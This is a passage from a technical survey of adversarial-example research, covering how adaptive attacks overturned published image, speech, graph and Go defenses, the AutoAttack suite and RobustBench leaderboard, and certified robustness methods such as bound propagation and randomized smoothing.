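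This happened with thermometer encoding, a defense that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding has no useful gradient, so its makers designed an attack for encoded images and used it for both training and testing. They reported a robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. As mentioned earlier, the defense did worse against examples made on another model, a sign of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's sudden jumps with a smooth ramp when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. Ordinary adversarial training scored 47% under their attacks, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. Without adversarial training, the encoding's accuracy fell from the 50% its makers had measured to 0% under the new attack.

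Another of the seven defenses rescales an image to a random size and pads it at a random position. The image starts 299 pixels wide and ends 331 pixels wide, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. The defense's developers attacked a small, fixed set of these combinations and called a broader attack "computationally impossible". Under their attack, the network's accuracy was 32.8% on images it had originally classified correctly. Athalye and colleagues avoided the need to try every combination by averaging the gradient over randomly drawn ones at each step. Accuracy fell to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten runs.

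### Defenses that had faced adaptive attacks

These studies changed how researchers test defenses. Almost no new defense papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. That year, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses from three leading conferences to see whether the better tests had produced reliable results, and published their findings in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. At least three of the thirteen papers still had no adaptive test. The researchers got past all thirteen defenses using well-known techniques. Twelve of the teams behind the defenses confirmed the results, and the other did not reply.

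The table gives examples from the 2018 and 2020 studies. Budgets and datasets differ between rows, so the scores do not rank the defenses.

| Defense | Re-tested | Claimed robust accuracy | Re-measured | What the original attack lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% | A usable gradient |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% | Averaging over the full range of random changes |
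| PixelDefend, which "purifies" images first | 2018 | 46% | 9% | A gradient that accounts for the purification |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% | A smoothed gradient |
| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57% | 5% | Numerically stable gradients |
| Ensemble diversity | 2020 | 48% | 0% | Enough steps of sufficient size |
| Mixup inference, with adversarial training | 2020 | 57% | 43.9% | Averaging over the defense's randomness |

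The ensemble-diversity defense trains several networks to make different predictions. Its makers tested it with many attacks, but these were all very similar, and each took only ten steps of a tenth of the budget. Such an attack can reach the edge of the budget only if every step goes in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%, and repeating the search three times lowered it to 7%. The makers could have made all of these changes themselves. A newer attack, which did not exist when they published the defense, removed the remaining accuracy.

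The k-Winners-Take-All defense keeps only the strongest signals in each layer and sets the others to zero, so tiny changes to an image cause large jumps in the output. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoother gradient from 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image at each of 100 steps. This takes a lot of computation, about two million copies per image, but the defense's creators had not claimed that it made attacks computationally demanding.

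Mixup inference, which blends each image with random others before classifying it, kept much more of its score. However, it built on an adversarially trained network that scored 42.5% by itself, so the blending added at most about 1.4 points. Several other defenses, including k-Winners-Take-All, scored worse when combined with adversarial training than adversarial training did alone.

No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues warn against using their attacks as templates. They also do not say that the ideas behind the defenses are worthless. Breaking a defense shows that its published score was too high, but a different version of the same technique might still help.

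### Speech, graphs and Go

One of the thirteen defenses, designed for speech recognition, transcribes the first half of a recording and checks whether the result matches the start of the full transcript. Its makers tried three kinds of adaptive attack, which sometimes failed even with no limit on how much they could change the recording. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign of an error in the attack. Their most important correction changed how the attack calculated the target for the shortened recording. The corrected attack always succeeded, and it typically needed only a slightly larger change than an attack on an undefended system (46 instead of 41, on a scale with 65,536 levels).

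Researchers working on graph neural networks repeated the mistakes of image researchers several years later. These networks classify items in a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations, and an attacker can add or remove links. In 2022, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues surveyed 49 defenses in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* and found that almost none had faced an adaptive attack. Developers had usually altered a graph to attack an ordinary network, then tested their defense on that altered graph. Before running any experiments, the team chose seven defenses, mostly the best-known one of each type. They designed an attack for each, after first adjusting the defenses' settings to make them more robust.

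The adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average, and almost half of the defenses did worse than an undefended network against attacks on the whole graph. The 40% is a relative drop in the area under a curve of accuracy against attack budget, not a drop in percentage points of accuracy. For attacks on the whole graph, the researchers counted only the accuracy above that of a network that ignores links. If that network scores 60% and the defense falls from 80% to 72%, accuracy drops by 8 points, but the counted part drops by 40%, from 20 points to 12.

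The worst result was for SVD-GCN, which replaces the graph with a simplified version that keeps only its strongest patterns. Existing attacks used up their allowed changes on links that the simplification removed. Mujkanovic and colleagues weighted each possible new link by how well it fitted the strongest patterns, so that their attack chose links that would remain. Changing 5% of the links after training reduced accuracy to 9%. SVD-GCN was one of the few defenses whose original paper included an adaptive attack, but that attack did far less damage.

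Go programs show that defenses can also fail for reasons unrelated to gradients. KataGo is an open-source program that plays Go much better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attacker that trains by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but never uses its gradients. It won 97% of games against one version of KataGo, even though human amateurs can beat the attacker. It leads KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe, and then captures the ring. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer.

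KataGo's developer then started a small share of training games from positions like these, and later versions defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against the improved program. One beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games, after training with 6% as much computing power as KataGo had used. It exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. The developer also added examples of this to the training games. Another new attacker used a larger ring and still beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move, though 64 are enough for superhuman play.

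Tseng and colleagues also tried two defenses of their own. The first alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version rarely lost to the attackers it had trained against, but a new one beat it in 81% of games at 512 steps of search. This attacker won only 4% at 4,096 steps, so the training had made attacks harder. The attacker from the last round did better against deeper search, winning 42% of games at 65,536 steps. The second defense replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, and the resulting program lost 78% of games at 65,536 steps to an attacker trained against it.

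Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the program to resist them. But most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People easily learn to avoid it, while the program did not generalize from one variation to the next.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes a similar problem in privacy research. Defenses meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training images changed the gradients that the attacks needed, but developers kept testing with fixed attacks and settings. Simple changes that adapted the attacks to the defenses recovered substantially more information. A 2025 study also re-tested twelve defenses for language models.

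### Recent image defenses

Tests of image defenses still contain basic errors. The SABRE defense was accepted at a major security conference in 2024. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) corrected one line of its evaluation code and reduced its robust accuracy to 0%. SABRE's developers revised it three times in response, and Carlini broke each new version with an equally small edit. Athalye and colleagues argued in 2018 that an adaptive attack must account for the current version of a defense, so every revision needs a new test.

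A study from March 2026 found a less obvious mistake, in which the attack's gradients worked but its goal was wrong. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) had proposed adding a "dummy" class for each real one. With ten real classes, the network has 20 outputs, including "cat" and "dummy cat". Training steers ordinary cat pictures toward "cat" and adversarially altered ones toward "dummy cat", and the system reports either answer as "cat". Adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images, and the dummy classes were meant to reduce that loss by letting the network treat ordinary and altered images differently.

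Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, explain why standard attacks failed. Let z be the network's logits, y the correct class, K the number of real classes, and y + K the matching dummy class. A standard attack tries to make some other output score higher than the correct class:

$$z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i < 0$$

The system gives a wrong answer only if some other output scores higher than both the correct class and its dummy:

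$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i < 0$$

Suppose an image scores 6 for "cat", 2 for "dummy cat" and 3 for "dog". An attack lowers "cat" to 3 and raises "dummy cat" to 7. This meets the standard goal of pushing the "cat" score below another score (3 − 7 = −4). But the system counts "dummy cat" as "cat", so it still answers "cat". The attack has moved the image in the direction that the network learned during training, and farther from a real error, because the lead over "dog" has grown from 6 − 3 = 3 to 7 − 3 = 4.

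Yu and colleagues designed a loss that pushes down both scores and puts more weight on whichever is higher. The weight on the correct class is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

and the dummy class gets 1 − α, where c controls how sharply the attack switches between them. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, AutoAttack had left the best-scoring version of the defense with a robust accuracy of 58.61% after 4,900 steps. The new attack did better than that within three steps. It reached 32.01% after 100 steps, and a longer version that also tried specific wrong classes reached 29.52%. Two related defenses fell from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%. A chart in the same paper gives 56.80% and 26.42% for the first defense, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the size of the drop is about the same.

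Tramèr and colleagues had described this kind of error in 2020. They call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a search that finds the highest possible value can fail to fool the model. Most checks for gradient masking detect a search that has stalled, so they can miss this problem when the attack is steadily increasing the wrong loss.

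### How representative the failures are

The defenses in these studies were not a random sample, so adding up the results does not show that nearly all defenses fail. The 2018 study comes closest to a fair sample because it covered every paper of a certain kind at one conference. Even if its nine defenses had been a random sample of all such defenses, seven out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 40% to 97%. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to illustrate different ideas, so when they expected two defenses to fail in the same way, they chose only one. They reported every defense they had selected, so they at least did not pick out the ones that broke.

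Other choices probably made the record look worse. Mujkanovic and colleagues left out adversarial training and related methods, which have the best record in earlier tests, and they note that Tramèr and colleagues did the same. A team that fails to break a defense also has less to publish, so some defenses may have survived attacks that nobody reported. On the other hand, researchers tend to choose defenses whose code they can get, and those that are hard to test may be worse than the rest.

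The robustness measured for adversarial training on images has largely held up under later attacks. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for either of the two adversarially trained defenses in their study. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a variant reported to keep 16% against perturbations half as large kept 15%. These scores are reliable but not high, since even the better network misclassifies more than half of the images under attack. Training only on ℓ∞ perturbations also gives limited robustness to perturbations whose size is measured in other ways.

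The results for Go look quite different, even though two of the Go defenses also trained on attacks. One likely reason is that an image budget limits attacks to a small region around each picture, which PGD can search again at every training step. A Go opponent can choose among a vast number of strategies, and each new attacker takes a long time to train, so KataGo trained against only a few attackers.

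Published defenses are harder to test again when their code is missing. Carlini and Wagner could not get code for seven of their ten detectors, even after writing to the developers. Only four of the nine defenses in the 2018 study had complete public code. By 2020, all thirteen teams had either published their code or shared it on request. Carlini and colleagues report that rebuilding the 2018 defenses took five times as long as attacking them. A rebuilt defense may also differ from the original in ways that affect the result. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask developers to release the trained model as well as the code, with a single command that runs the whole defense on one input.

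An attack can be quick when working code is available. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour for a first successful attack on one graph defense and three days for SVD-GCN. Automation could reduce the time further. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could break published defenses without help. The agent that did best on exercise-style problems broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real defenses. A stronger model broke 21% of the real defenses. Those results date from March 2025, and language models have become much better at programming since then.

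## Standard attack suites and leaderboards

Many published defenses scored too high because their makers chose and tuned the attacks themselves. One remedy is to run the same attacks on every model, with settings fixed in advance. The best-known suite of this kind is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). They found that even papers that tried to follow published testing advice could overestimate robustness, and they blamed the need to adjust attacks by hand for each new defense.

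### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack uses two versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that chooses its own step size. Each search takes 100 steps and starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. APGD checks its progress at set points, the first after 22 steps. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. This lets it explore the permitted region with large steps before refining the result with small ones. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, and most of the exceptions had masked gradients.

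One version of APGD uses cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when a model is very confident. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{\text{first}} - z_{\text{third}}}$$

The numerator is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct class's logit, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 6 and the next two have 3 and 1, the loss is (3 − 6)/(6 − 1) = −0.6. Multiplying all the logits by 100 still gives −0.6, so enlarging a model's logits does not hide the gradient of this loss. One network in the study had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy and 41.16% under APGD with the new loss. AutoAttack runs APGD with the new loss once for each of the nine most likely wrong classes, using a slightly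 modified denominator.

The other two attacks are FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) and Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong answer, again trying nine wrong classes. Square Attack is a black-box method that changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that push the model toward a wrong answer, using up to 5,000 queries. It needs no gradient, so it can succeed where gradient masking stops the others.

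Croce and Hein call the suite "parameter-free" because a tester supplies only the model, the images and the perturbation budget. The suite does contain many constants, such as the 75% threshold, but they fixed these once for all models and datasets. Fixing them prevents common mistakes, such as taking too few steps or steps that are too small.

### Scoring each image by its worst result

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly after every attack. With n images, and with x_i^(k) as the version of image i that attack k produces, the score is

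$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\min_{k}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{(k)}) = y_i\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a single successful attack sets an image's contribution to zero. The program saves time by running each attack only on the images for which all earlier attacks failed.

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and three attacks each cut its accuracy to 60% by succeeding on 30 of those 90. If all three succeeded on the same 30 images, the combined robust accuracy is still 60%. If no two succeeded on the same image, together they succeeded on all 90, and the combined accuracy is zero. If the successes were independent, it would be 90% × (2/3)³ ≈ 27%. The average of the three scores is 60% in every case, so it is a poor guide to what an attacker with all three methods could do.

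Real attacks succeed on many of the same inputs. On one network by Wang and Zhang, accuracy fell from 92.82% on clean inputs to 69.62% under APGD with cross-entropy, 66.77% under Square Attack, 29.73% under APGD with the new loss, and 29.10% under FAB. The four attacks together lowered it to 26.93%, but it would have fallen to about 5% if their successes had been independent. Wang and Zhang had reported 66.9%, which was 40 points too high. A tester who tried only APGD with cross-entropy and Square Attack would still have thought that figure was about right, because two very different methods gave similar results.

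### Results for more than 50 models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recently published defense papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers reported. The median drop was about 4 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models, and more than 30 points for eight of those. Those 13 are about a quarter of the models, although *Auto-ART* describes overestimates of more than 10 points "in most cases". Some of the original scores came from only part of the test set, so a few of the smallest differences may be due to chance.

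In the one exception, the model's accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack, compared with the 52.81% its makers had reported. Their attack needed much more computation, running PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

The results also support using several kinds of attack. Compared with the best single attack on the same model, APGD with cross-entropy was worse by up to 89 points, Square Attack by up to 70 and FAB by up to 59. APGD with the new loss was never more than 12 points worse.

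### RobustBench's entry rules and warnings

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. The leaderboard accepts only models that generally have nonzero gradients, involve no randomness and do not run an optimization loop to classify an image. Defenses that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model more robust, and the organizers knew of no standard test reliable for all of them.

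Entrants must have a public paper and give the organizers the trained model, so that the organizers can run AutoAttack themselves. The leaderboard may temporarily list a model that its makers have not shared, but marks the result as unverified. A separate column shows the best-known robust accuracy, which is the lowest score from AutoAttack or any other reported attack.

A warning appears if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks have finished, because such a drop may be a sign of gradient masking. The organizers added the warning after testing a k-Winners-Take-All network whose makers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for most of the reduction beyond what the white-box attacks achieved. Using 30 restarts of Square Attack instead of a single run lowered the score to 7.40%.

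### The leading models

In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 robust models for CIFAR-10 at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the newest from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a paper from June, still ranks April's top model first. The table shows the top six models and, for comparison, an early adversarially trained network and an ordinary one.

| Rank | Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
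|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | A smaller network by Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | A network with a redesigned architecture | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | A network trained with images from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
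| 6 | MixedNUTS, which combines a robust and an ordinary network | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| 79 | Mądry and colleagues' network | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| 99 | An ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Robust accuracy has risen by about 30 percentage points since Mądry and colleagues' network, but the top-ranked model still misclassifies more than a quarter of the attacked images. Results from human raters suggest a ceiling of about 90%, well above that model's score.

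The leader's clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the ordinary network in the table, but this gap understates how much accuracy networks lose when they are made robust, because the leader is much larger and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 98 robust models with better reference points. The ten most robust averaged 93.65% on unaltered images, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier. For 41 models, Bunzel found the accuracy of an ordinary network with an identical architecture, and the robust versions were 7.92 points lower on average.

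Bunzel names the MeanSparse model as the most robust because it has the highest AutoAttack score, but it ranks second on the best-known scores. MeanSparse is an addition to a finished network that suppresses small variations in its internal signals. This interferes with the gradient, much as rounding does, and attackers can get around it with BPDA, which substitutes a smoother function when computing gradients. A defense that added a differential-equation layer (a neural ODE) to an existing network also lost its apparent advantage when the attacker made adversarial examples on the original network and tried them on the modified one. The table uses this list and RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100.

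| Addition | Original network, AutoAttack | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best-known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on the fourth-ranked CIFAR-10 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on the CIFAR-100 leader | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE layer, on a 2021 CIFAR-10 model | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

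In all four cases, the addition seemed to improve robustness by 1 to 5 points, but an attack suited to it showed that the modified network was less robust than the original. The leaderboard's automatic warning flags the neural ODE model but none of the MeanSparse models, so a score without a warning may still be wrong, and the lack of one is weak evidence that the score is right.

AutoAttack appears to be much more accurate for plain adversarial training. A newer general-purpose attack, MALT, lowered the CIFAR-100 leader's score by only 0.01 points. Croce and colleagues reported a difference of 0.03 points between the best and second-best attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which many researchers have attacked. Researchers have attacked other entries less, and an unchanged best-known score may only mean that nobody has submitted a stronger attack.

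### Tests of the attacks themselves

A standard attack gives comparable results only if everyone runs the same code. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 summary of the AttackBench project, gives three reasons why comparisons between attacks are often unreliable. Researchers test attacks on different models and measure success differently, for example by the success rate at one perturbation budget or by the median perturbation size. Developers of software libraries rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code. Some attacks also get more computing time than others, through repeated restarts or a search for better settings.

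AttackBench tests every attack on the same models, with the same limit on the total number of model runs and gradient calculations. It also keeps the best perturbation an attack finds, even if the search later moves away from it. It compared 102 attack implementations on nine networks, in more than 800 configurations, and only a few implementations consistently did better than the rest.

APGD was among the best attacks, but its performance depended on the library. On CIFAR-10, one library's version scored 90.9% on AttackBench's scale, where 100% matches the best known results. The version in ART, another library, scored 26%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* attributes such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A paper that reports using APGD without giving the library and settings therefore omits information readers need.

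In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues tested whether AutoAttack needs all four of its attacks by adding them one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For three adversarially trained models at the 8/255 budget, the two APGD attacks found almost every adversarial example. Adding FAB and Square Attack raised the share of misclassified images by at most 0.2 percentage points, but on one model it increased the average number of model runs and gradient calculations per image from 1,440 to 6,683.

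The fourth model had masked gradients. The APGD attacks reduced its accuracy to 24.4%, FAB did not lower it further, and Square Attack reduced it to 13.5%. Random starting points and averaging over repeated gradient calculations had little effect on the three adversarially trained models.

Melis and colleagues conclude that the last two attacks are mostly wasted effort on models without gradient masking. This finding is useful for developers who test many versions of an adversarially trained model. But a tester often doesn't know whether a new defense masks gradients. Four models are also too few to show that FAB is unnecessary. FAB was the most effective single attack on several of the models Croce and Hein tested, including Wang and Zhang's.

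Shortened tests also make scores harder to compare. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used three attacks and a quarter of the test images. Its scores were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's, a difference larger than the gap between the fourth- and fifth-ranked models.

### The argument over standardization

Adaptive attacks take a lot of time, and their results depend on who designs them. An earlier website, RobustML, relied entirely on attacks that researchers submitted, but Croce and colleagues say too few did so to give a full picture of the field. A standard suite gives every model at least one serious test. It would have exposed most of the large overestimates of robustness in Croce and Hein's study before publication, without anyone having to study the defenses.

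A fixed test can also mislead when developers use it to choose which version of a defense to publish. If they try many versions and publish the one with the highest AutoAttack score, they will tend to pick a version whose score overstates its robustness, even if they aren't trying to game the test. Croce and colleagues invite outside attacks partly to guard against this.

The suite also builds in an assumption about what counts as a successful attack. The dummy-class defenses whose robustness it overestimated have usable gradients, no randomness and no optimization loop, so the three entry rules would not exclude them. Yu and colleagues argue that researchers usually design tests with existing defenses in mind, so a new kind of defense can make the tests outdated.

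Leaderboard scores for one perturbation budget are weak evidence of how models handle other changes to an image. In the leaderboard's documentation, Croce and colleagues give an example in which they tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavorable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the 15 or so standard corruptions. Croce and colleagues state that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

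Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the "minimal test" for a new defense, not as the strongest possible attack. In their version for defenses that use randomness, APGD averages 20 gradient calculations at each step, and Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the point where the model's answer changes that a little randomness can change it back. In all nine tests of randomized models, this version gave a lower accuracy than the models' developers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in seven.

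RobustBench excludes randomized defenses because averaging gradients is not always enough to attack them effectively. For models with zero gradients, Croce and colleagues suggest BPDA or another attack designed for the specific defense. Models that run an optimization loop usually need attacks that combine several hand-designed losses. The organizers say they will relax the entry rules if someone develops a reliable standard test for these defenses.

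## Mathematical guarantees of robustness

All the robust accuracies discussed so far came from attacks, so a better attack could still lower them. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the model's answer on a particular input. This guarantee holds only if the proof and the software behind it are correct. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right and that also have a certificate. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because inputs without a certificate may also be robust. Accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound.

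The upper bound from attacks and the lower bound from certification can be close together or far apart. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compared two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture at a budget of 8/255. The network trained for certification scored 36.69% under AutoAttack and had a certified accuracy of 35.84%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. The network with ordinary adversarial training scored higher under AutoAttack, at 41.99%, but the verification program could not certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. The researchers therefore put its certified accuracy at about zero. Ten images are a small sample, and ten failures would be compatible with the program being able to certify up to a quarter of all images. Even so, most of that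 network's apparent robustness is unproven.

For a linear classifier, the upper and lower bounds are equal. The cat picture from earlier has a score of 0.5, and the smallest shift that changes the answer is about 4.2/255 per input, so no change within a smaller ℓ∞ budget can alter the answer. The exact ℓ2 certificate is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, 0.5 / (0.01 × √3,072) ≈ 0.90.

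### Exact verification

Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged (on) and replace negative ones with zero (off). Once a tester fixes which units are on, the network is linear, and a standard optimization program can find the worst perturbation for that pattern. An exact verifier has to cover every on-off pattern that the permitted perturbations can produce. If it finishes, it returns either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists among those perturbations.

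The number of activation patterns can double with every unit that could be either active or inactive. ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, has 300 units per network, so each network can have up to 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, cites a 2017 proof that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. All known methods for such problems can take exponentially long in the worst case.

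Current verifiers save time by using branch and bound. The program first computes a quick, cautious bound on the worst case. If the bound is too loose to settle the question, the program picks a unit, treats its on and off cases separately, and computes a tighter bound for each. A single bound often rules out a huge number of on-off patterns.

Verification still fails on many images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of six image classifiers trained for certification. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, checked 10,000 images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, using about 35 days of computing time on them without reaching an answer.

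Timeouts can affect which network looks better. At a budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, one network had a certified accuracy of 66.04% and timeouts on 6.58% of images, so its true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. A wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.28% and timeouts on 14.33%, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. The wider network may therefore be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

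### Bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is much faster because it does not compute the exact worst case. It starts with the range of values that each input can take. For a pixel value of 100 and a budget of 8, this is 92 to 108. It then computes a range for every unit in the next layer, and continues layer by layer until it has a range for each class score. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no change within the budget can alter the prediction.

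Interval arithmetic usually gives ranges that are too wide, because it ignores how the values of different units are related. Suppose two units carry the same value x, between −1 and 1, and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so a robust network can fail to get a certificate. Tighter methods describe each unit with linear functions of the input, so the two copies of x can cancel. The best verifiers combine these methods with branch and bound.

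Developers can also train a network so that the bounds work well on it. This is called certified training, and it minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, such as IBP's, while adversarial training minimizes a lower bound. Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds than IBP's gives worse results. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma cite earlier work that attributes this to tighter bounds being harder to optimize. The leading methods for ReLU networks now combine IBP with adversarial examples.

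Another approach limits a network's sensitivity by design. The Lipschitz constant L is the most that a network's output can change per unit of change in its input. If F_y is the highest class score and F_j the next highest, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

$$R = \frac{F_y - F_j}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

Computing this certificate takes only one run of the network. But for an ordinary network, the easily computed upper bound on L is usually too large for the certificate to be useful, so developers build each layer to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Brau and colleagues show that a large lead over the other classes does not guarantee robustness. On one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network's lead of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of 0.24.

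### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy with an ordinary network, and take the most common answer. The noise for each input value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. This method doesn't require analyzing the network's internals. The certificate applies to the voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, not to the network itself.

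Let p be a lower bound on the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p.

The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, the whole cloud shifts by δ, but a small shift leaves most of it where it was. Cohen and colleagues ask which network, among all those that give the winning answer with probability p on the original cloud, would lose the most from this shift. It turns out to be a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, the probability of the winning answer falls to

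$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

The worst-case linear classifier's probability of keeping its original answer stays above one half as long as the size of δ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other network does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for any architecture and training method. This radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), is also the largest that anyone can prove from p alone, because the worst-case linear classifier changes its answer just beyond it.

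Nobody can compute the true probability exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 new copies to find a lower bound on its probability with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. At this confidence level, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a test set of 10,000 images could produce about ten wrong certificates.

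Suppose σ is 0.25, for pixel values between 0 and 1, and the lower bound p is 0.99. Then

R = 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 0.25 × 2.326 ≈ 0.58

An attacker limited to this radius of 0.58 could change a single value by 148 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, the radius allows 0.58 / √3,072 ≈ 0.0105 for each, or about 2.7/255. The certificate therefore guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations only up to about 2.7/255, well short of the usual 8/255.

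| Lower bound p | Certified ℓ2 radius at σ = 0.25 | Guaranteed ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.3/255 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.5/255 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 2.7/255 |
| 0.999 | 0.77 | 3.6/255 |

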